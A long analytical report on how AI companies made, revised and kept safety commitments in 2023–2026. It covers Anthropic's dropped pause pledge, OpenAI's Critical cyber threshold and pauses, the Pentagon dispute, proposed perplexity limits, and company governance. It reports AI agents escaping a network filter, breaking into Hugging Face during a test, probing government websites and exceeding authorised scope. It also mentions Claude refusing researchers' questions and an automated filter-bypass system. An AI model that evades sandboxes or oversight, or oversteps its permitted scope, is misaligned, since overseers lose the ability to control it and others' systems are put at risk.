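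Anthropic (2026) also reviewed its own compliance and lists on its policy updates page the shortfalls it found in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late and left standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques could have made a model look less capable than it was, and a commitment tied to a capability threshold depends on measuring capability correctly.

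GovAI names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that have since drawn on these frameworks. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company can be fined for breaking a promise it makes there. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets such laws, and kept the practices that go beyond them in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic had already split its documents in a similar way. This split gives the companies legal certainty, but it leaves their most demanding promises in the documents they can most easily change.

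### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The safety levels in Anthropic's first policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
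| September 2023 | 1.0 | Anthropic commits to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | More flexible tests, at longer intervals |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Commitment to pause whatever rivals do removed; public safety goals and risk reports added |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Anthropic clarifies that it may still choose to pause |
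| April 2026 | 3.2 | An outside trust can request external reviews of risk reports |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Threshold for automated research revised |

Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit" to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

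Part of this argument holds up, because a pause by one company delays a capability by no more than that company's lead over its rivals. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because keeping it might become too burdensome, before any rival had made it so. The timing also suggests that the promise was close to taking effect. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that its newest model did not cross an important threshold for automated research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence.

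The pledge now applies only in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its safeguards match theirs.

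That leaves out what seems the most likely case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Few people would call that a significant lead. The other condition resembles the one Joliot set in 1939, when he told Szilard that a pact would work only if it covered every laboratory.

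Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, has listed the change among his reasons for doubting what Anthropic stands for, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered by listing costly decisions, including strict filtering of biological questions, the delay of a model called Mythos and the company's dispute with the Pentagon. These decisions show that Anthropic is willing to lose money for safety, but they don't replace the pledge, because outsiders could have used it to predict what the company would do next time.

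Supporters and critics also disagree about what Anthropic originally promised. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person argued that the earlier idea had always worked through government policy and included escape clauses. Another replied that a promise to delay "if needed" would be odd if it carried the unstated condition "unless other groups are not also delaying". The 2024 clause on rivals supports the first reading, but it applied only if a rival created a serious risk for the world, and it obliged Anthropic to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the government to act.

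The outcome is therefore "rewritten". Anthropic has replaced the pledge with safety goals that it describes as public targets, not hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal ahead of schedule in October by building an automated system to find ways around its filters on biological weapons. The company can still pause voluntarily, and at the end of November it announced that it had postponed a training run by at least six weeks.

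Earlier that month the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its stock-market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary in Swedish. If so, the new version has begun to constrain the company within nine months, though activating part of it does not necessarily mean a pause.

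### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

OpenAI's equivalent promise was tested in the summer of 2026. Its framework rates a model's cybersecurity ability as Critical if the model can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. If a model reached that level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

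The experts in Fortune's headline were reacting to an attack in July. During a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not classified the models involved as Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold.

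By then OpenAI had put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold while it improved its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was also rewriting the framework. Its stated reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), was that models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly imagined in 2023.

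OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing the model but restricted the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers.

| What the framework required at Critical | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it had specified Critical safeguards | Paused some training in August, before it had classified Astra as Critical |
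| Reduce the risks of development sufficiently | Tightened isolation, network access and monitoring; judged for itself when this was enough |
| Reduce the risks of release sufficiently | Released Astra two days after classifying it, with some functions restricted |

OpenAI can fairly say that it acted early. It paused on preliminary evidence, although a stricter reading of its promise would have let it wait for a formal decision, and it gave up valuable training time. The promise's wording also supports OpenAI's case, since a company can "specify" a safeguard by writing down what would be needed.

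OpenAI had promised to halt development, but it halted only parts of it. Because the company chose the date of the classification, it could resume its largest run before the threshold officially applied. It began releasing the model only two days after declaring it Critical, which suggests that it had already settled the question of safeguards. Outsiders could not check that judgement against a fixed standard, because OpenAI was rewriting the standard at the time.

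### Limits on military use

Google made the best-known promise about weapons. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company pledged not to build AI for weapons or other technology whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote on the company's blog that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security.

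Google kept the pledge for more than six and a half years, but for most of that time it had less to lose by doing so, because armed forces began to want general-purpose language models only in the last two or three years.

Anthropic never renounced military work, and the American government uses a version of its model called ClaudeGov. In a 2026 dispute, the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After negotiations failed, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. This allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, including work by other contractors.

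Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under one of them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found the designation invalid under the statute and unconstitutional as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, whereas the law in the California case concerns an adversary. The majority decided that the government did not have to prove bad intent, and found that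 Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court grants a rehearing, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under the second law, while the California injunction blocks it from using the first.

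The government's case has some merit. Officials told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and they feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. If an army depends on a supplier's judgement about which lawful orders to support, the supplier has a kind of veto. But the Pentagon could have bought a different model without declaring Anthropic a security risk, and it kept using ClaudeGov after the designation.

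Seventeen former national security officials argued more broadly, in a brief to the court, that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to such a designation. The designation reverses the government's position of 2023, when the White House asked companies to promise safeguards. Most of the promises in this history came under pressure from rivals, but here the pressure came from the government, which was also a customer.

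Anthropic has kept its two limits so far, but has lost federal business and spent months in court as a result. The limits apply only to Anthropic, so the Pentagon can look for another supplier that will accept its terms.

### OpenAI's proposed thresholds

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for developers to agree on common limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify that milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

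On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also wrote that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would mainly ask whether people can still monitor the model.

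OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each token, or piece of text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/10 every time, its perplexity is 10, the same as if it were picking at random from ten options. For N tokens, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N), where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

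A single number such as perplexity is easier to compare than a promise to behave responsibly, but companies could calculate it differently. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16 and the word is one token, the perplexity is 16. If another company's software splits the same word into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, the perplexity is 4, although the model predicts the word no better. Developers would have to agree on the text and on how to divide it into tokens.

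Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The second problem is more serious, because a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much more capable. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations. It published its own perplexity figures over several years, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code.

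Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes sacrifices for safety without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If each laboratory would prefer to comply as long as the others did (an assurance game), a shared and verifiable measure could remove much of that difficulty. If each would gain by cheating whatever the others did (a prisoner's dilemma), they would also need a penalty for cheating. OpenAI doesn't specify how standards would be enforced or what role governments would play.

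Amodei had offered an answer to that a few hours earlier, calling for a law under which government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test frontier models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. In its post, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and asks every laboratory to promise the same. The post does not name a perplexity at which OpenAI would stop if the others refused. Pachocki thinks AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, which would give the companies about a year to agree on a perplexity at which to stop.

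## Models and findings that AI developers held back

OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits would apply to future models, but developers have also held back models they had already built, beginning with OpenAI in 2019. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training and kept mathematical discoveries secret.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible English. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a paper and a version with less than a tenth as many parameters, but withheld the full model. According to the software blog Tech Trenches, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the research team that built GPT-2.

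OpenAI called its plan for GPT-2 a staged release. It published larger versions in May and August 2019 and watched for misuse. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish his copy, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy on 22 August. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000 and argued that many others could do the same.

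OpenAI published the full model on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had withheld the model for almost nine months, including nearly eleven weeks after the Brown graduates released a comparable one. Leahy had agreed to wait although OpenAI had no authority over him, but one refusal was enough to make the capability public, as Joliot's refusal had been in 1939.

The lack of misuse doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to wait. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough to need a delay. Some researchers suspected that it was a publicity stunt, and critics have said the same about most later delays.

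Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had also delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. Most people learned of the delay only afterwards, so they had no chance to question it.

### Claude Mythos

The main acts of restraint in 2026 differed in what prompted them and in what they left out.

| Restraint | Trigger | Length or condition for ending | Exemptions |
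|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos-class models | Skill at cyberattacks | February to June | Partners working on cyber defence |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks in August; largest run held until 28 August | Other training |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions | Critical cyber rating | Since 3 September | A small group of testers |
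| OpenAI pauses work with its most capable models | An agent evaded a network filter | Until OpenAI is confident in added safeguards | Less capable models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its permitted scope in tests | October release cancelled | None reported |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | A higher standard for security and alignment | November to January, or longer | Smaller research runs; existing models |
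| Anthropic holds back new frontier models | Filters against misuse fell short | Until the filters improve | Existing models |
| Anthropic bars each new frontier model from capability research | The risk of AI speeding up its own development | 14 days per model | Safety, security and alignment work |

In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's account of how Anthropic held back its first Mythos-class models. Anthropic had the models in February but let only a small group of partners use them, for work on cyber defence. It made Mythos-class models generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. According to The Decoder, the first one open to the public was Claude Fable 5.

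Tech Trenches says that, despite the restricted release, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April. Early access helps partners repair their systems, but each additional partner gives intruders another possible way in.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Holding Mythos back for four months gave the public at most that much extra time, and would have given less if a rival had released a comparable model sooner. In October, about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, the company said that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, nearly matched it at exploiting software flaws. Zhipu therefore did not reduce the time gained, although an American rival might have.

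Defenders can use four months to fix flaws. But Zhipu publishes the weights of its GLM models, and people who run their own copies can remove safeguards that Anthropic would enforce on its own servers. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which favours tight limits on chip exports to China and so has a reason to stress how close Chinese models are.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and, for two weeks, paused the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in the same month it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

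OpenAI held back part of GPT-6 Astra while selling the model. The version that ordinary users received in September refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also said the company planned to widen access and relax the safeguards through its Daybreak programme. This form of restraint costs a developer much less than withholding the whole model, so it is easier to sustain. However, it depends on filters recognising dangerous requests, and it does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions unprompted.

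That second problem led to the September pause. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to block internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and announced by 25 September that it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. Both may have contributed.

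This pause was broader than the August pause because it covered testing and internal use as well as training. The July attack on Hugging Face had happened during a test, so withholding a model from customers would not have prevented it. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the company to decide when to resume and what safeguards were sufficient.

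A few days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised in internal tests. OpenAI had refused certain customers access to Astra's cyber functions, but it could not solve this problem the same way because the fault was in the model's own behaviour.

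### Anthropic's three measures

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed legislation and listed things Anthropic had already done. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

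In the most widely reported measure, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its general abilities from a very large body of data. Amodei said the company had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

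Mathur says Anthropic is using the time to strengthen alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It has moved dozens of technical staff to these areas and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei thinks that number is typical of what AI is now finding across the industry, but it also suggests how exposed the company's models had been.

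The delay exempts Anthropic's existing models, which remain on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller internal research continues, and that Amodei says this will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

Some coverage confused Anthropic's hold on new releases with the training delay, which was a separate measure. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, opens by describing the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but the passage he quotes gives no fixed length for the release hold. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable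 models required. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called these delays costly.

The hold did not mean Anthropic had stopped launching products. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had updated its top models in recent months, and Tech Trenches dates the latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to 9 November. The hold may have begun after that date, since Amodei described it as recent, or it may apply only to more capable models.

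The last measure concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company calls this an experiment. Safety and security staff can use the model as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

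### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race as close as the one among American developers. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated its effect on when dangerous AI would arrive, rather than on Anthropic's competitive position. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay to pretraining sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days in the group's forecasting model. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

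The number is small because the delay happens only once and research continues during it. The 14-day rule would instead apply to each new frontier model. Lifland's group projects that if Anthropic followed the rule throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks. Automation of nearly all white-collar work would be delayed by about four weeks. With a 60 to 90-day wait, the first delay would be about two months and the second three and a half to five months.

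Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. The results also assume that Anthropic will continue its experiment, which it has not promised to do and may end at any time. They measure only time, so if the new clusters stop someone from stealing a model, the six weeks will have been more useful than the three-day delay suggests. Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

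### What rivals did meanwhile

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted access to it, but then sped up its releases. A post on Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI had by then given up its October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so Google faced weaker competition when it launched these models.

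Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, but he also said that Meta had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Even if a rival such as Google releases a dangerous capability first, Anthropic's delay might still do some good by giving the company time to improve security and alignment. Better security makes it harder for a rival or a foreign state to steal Anthropic's model, and better alignment reduces the chance that the model causes an accident.

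The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than six weeks relative to its closest competitor. One reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, the two companies kept roughly the same relative positions, as the biologists of 1974 did, and Google gained on both.

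Chinese developers are further behind. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and GLM-5.3's eight-month lag falls within that range. A six-week delay would use up an eighth of a twelve-month lead or a quarter of a six-month one, so Anthropic could stay ahead after one such delay but not after many in a row.

### Can outsiders tell that a company has paused?

The public could see that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2, because anyone can check whether a model has been released, though they had to take the company's reasons on trust. A delay to training is much harder to observe. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough.

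Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that the delay might not change Anthropic's plans. The company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend its computing power on the later stages of their training anyway, and simply be calling that gap a pause. A third reader replied that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose such a public falsehood.

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, filed before its stock-market listing, is the best public evidence that the delay is real. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed there, among the risks to investors, that it had put off pretraining its next base model by over a month to better protect the weights from theft. A company can face legal claims over false statements in a prospectus, and even Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, accepts that some part of the schedule changed.

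Verifying a pause partly means confirming that the training run is not taking place. Seismometers can detect most nuclear tests, but a computing cluster can switch from pretraining to serving customers without a distant observer noticing. Someone with access to the cluster's records could tell the difference, and Johnson reports that Anthropic has given several outside evaluators "employee-like access".

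Outsiders would also need to establish that the run would have taken place without the pause. Records from the cluster cannot establish this, because they show only what the company did. Outsiders would need a plan the company drew up before deciding to wait, preferably one it had already given to somebody else. Plans also change for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or a disappointing experiment, and a company that would have been late anyway can truthfully say that it used the extra time for safety.

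The 14-day rule is harder still to check. An inspector would have to decide whether each research job was meant to improve capability or safety. Some research does both, and Anthropic currently decides how to classify it. Amodei acknowledged the general problem in September, when he wrote of the company's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this remark in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

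### Caution as marketing

Rod Trent, a blogger, wrote after the September essay that Anthropic already has a marketing department, and that "it is called 'existential risk.'" In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) argues that talk of pacing the frontier protects the companies already at the frontier. Tech Trenches makes a similar argument based on timing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and he published the second eleven days after the company's listing. The essay presented the delay as an example of leadership, though the prospectus had listed it as a risk.

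The dates alone are weak evidence. Anthropic released models or raised money so often in 2026 that almost any announcement would have fallen close to one or the other, and Tech Trenches concedes that it cannot prove anyone timed the announcements.

The share price is not much better as evidence. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. Investors evidently did not see the six-week delay as a serious loss. But a major index was adding the company at the close that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

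Amodei's theory makes the two motives hard to separate. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and relies on market forces to spread them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This works only if caution helps Anthropic attract staff and customers. A delay that was good publicity was therefore not necessarily insincere.

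The theory gives Anthropic a reason to prefer acts of caution that people notice over equally useful ones that they don't, and less reason to make sacrifices that staff and customers would not reward. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes does not, and that circumstances outsiders cannot see have sometimes forced its decisions.

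A better test of a company's sincerity is what it gives up when the loss is large and a rival is gaining. Anthropic comes closest to meeting it with Mythos, a finished product that it withheld for four months, and it says it lost part of its lead as a result. OpenAI also made a real sacrifice when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although a model that exceeds the limits set for it might have been hard to sell. It is too early to judge the delay to pretraining. If Google is ahead in January and Anthropic's security work is unfinished, Amodei will have to decide whether to keep to his schedule or wait until the work meets his standard.

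### The weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

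The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies say this announcement referred to their discoveries. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the NSA addressed the announcement to the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems.

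Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected systems. They have restricted access to the findings inside the companies, and are strengthening the safeguards on their models to prevent anyone from using them to develop similar attacks. These measures are meant to give defenders time. A programmer can often repair faulty software with an update, but a weakness in the mathematics may require everyone who relies on it to replace the whole method. The two companies expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

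Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published papers on a different kind of cryptography, and readers could easily confuse the two. One paper described an attack on lattice-based encryption, which relies on mathematical problems about regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack is impossible in practice because the necessary quantum computer would contain more atoms than the observable universe. The attack does not affect RSA, a method used across the internet, and a fairly simple change would protect closely related lattice methods. Anthropic showed drafts to independent cryptographers and the government before publishing.

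The companies say the findings they withheld have nothing to do with the lattice papers and do not affect the main post-quantum standards. Those standards also use lattices, so the timing could have led people to think that officials were telling them to adopt a system AI had just broken. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told NPR that future technology might exploit the vulnerability the lattice papers suggest.

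Anthropic's two decisions follow the same principle. It published an attack that nobody can carry out but that helps cryptographers improve their designs, and it withheld weaknesses in cryptography that people still depend on. Disclosing that a weakness exists, even without the method, tells capable rivals that there is something to find, a drawback that also appeared in the bird flu dispute of 2012. Two laboratories found such weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that a third will. The companies seem to expect this, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs".

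The government may have wanted the companies to hold back more than they did. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately answer questions about the report. The joint statement suggests that the research is continuing. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

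Her argument is strong if hostile laboratories are close behind, because defenders need to know what those laboratories are about to find. But a spy could steal the details of any new weakness that a company discovers and stores, and Anthropic was delaying its next model partly because it did not consider its security good enough. The withheld methods will stay dangerous until most of the internet has changed its encryption, which will probably take much longer than it takes Anthropic and OpenAI to change theirs.

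## Boards, outside evaluators and staff in AI companies

Company executives made nearly all of the 2026 decisions to hold back models and can reverse them. The main exception was in June, when the US government forced Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes this as proof that the government can switch off the most powerful models overnight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites Anthropic's models as an example of a de facto market ban through export controls. Anthropic was selling newer versions by the autumn.

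Apart from governments, the bodies with the most formal power over a developer are a committee at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic.

### A committee and a trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left that September, when it became an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would stay with the non-profit foundation that controls the business.

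This power is more secure than most company promises because OpenAI made the commitment to two state officials. But the foundation's directors choose the committee, and at the time of the agreement nearly all of them also sat on the board of the business. Kolter, a director who did not, declined in 2025 to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether executives take care to satisfy the committee or it has never objected to anything. It is also unclear whether the committee had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

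Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct power. It holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security and no financial stake in the company. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to replace enough directors to form a board willing to dismiss him or block a model. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved GPT-6.1, two days after rating it Critical. A trust that works as slowly as Anthropic's is therefore better suited to a long dispute about a company's direction than to one about a single release.

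The known interventions of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are mostly appointments to the company's board, including those of the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed a release.

Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. They decide by majority how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This protects the company from investors who want faster growth, but it also means only the trust can overrule the founders.

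Because the trust controls a majority of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee of two directors, neither of whom is a founder.

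### Google in 2019 and OpenAI in 2023

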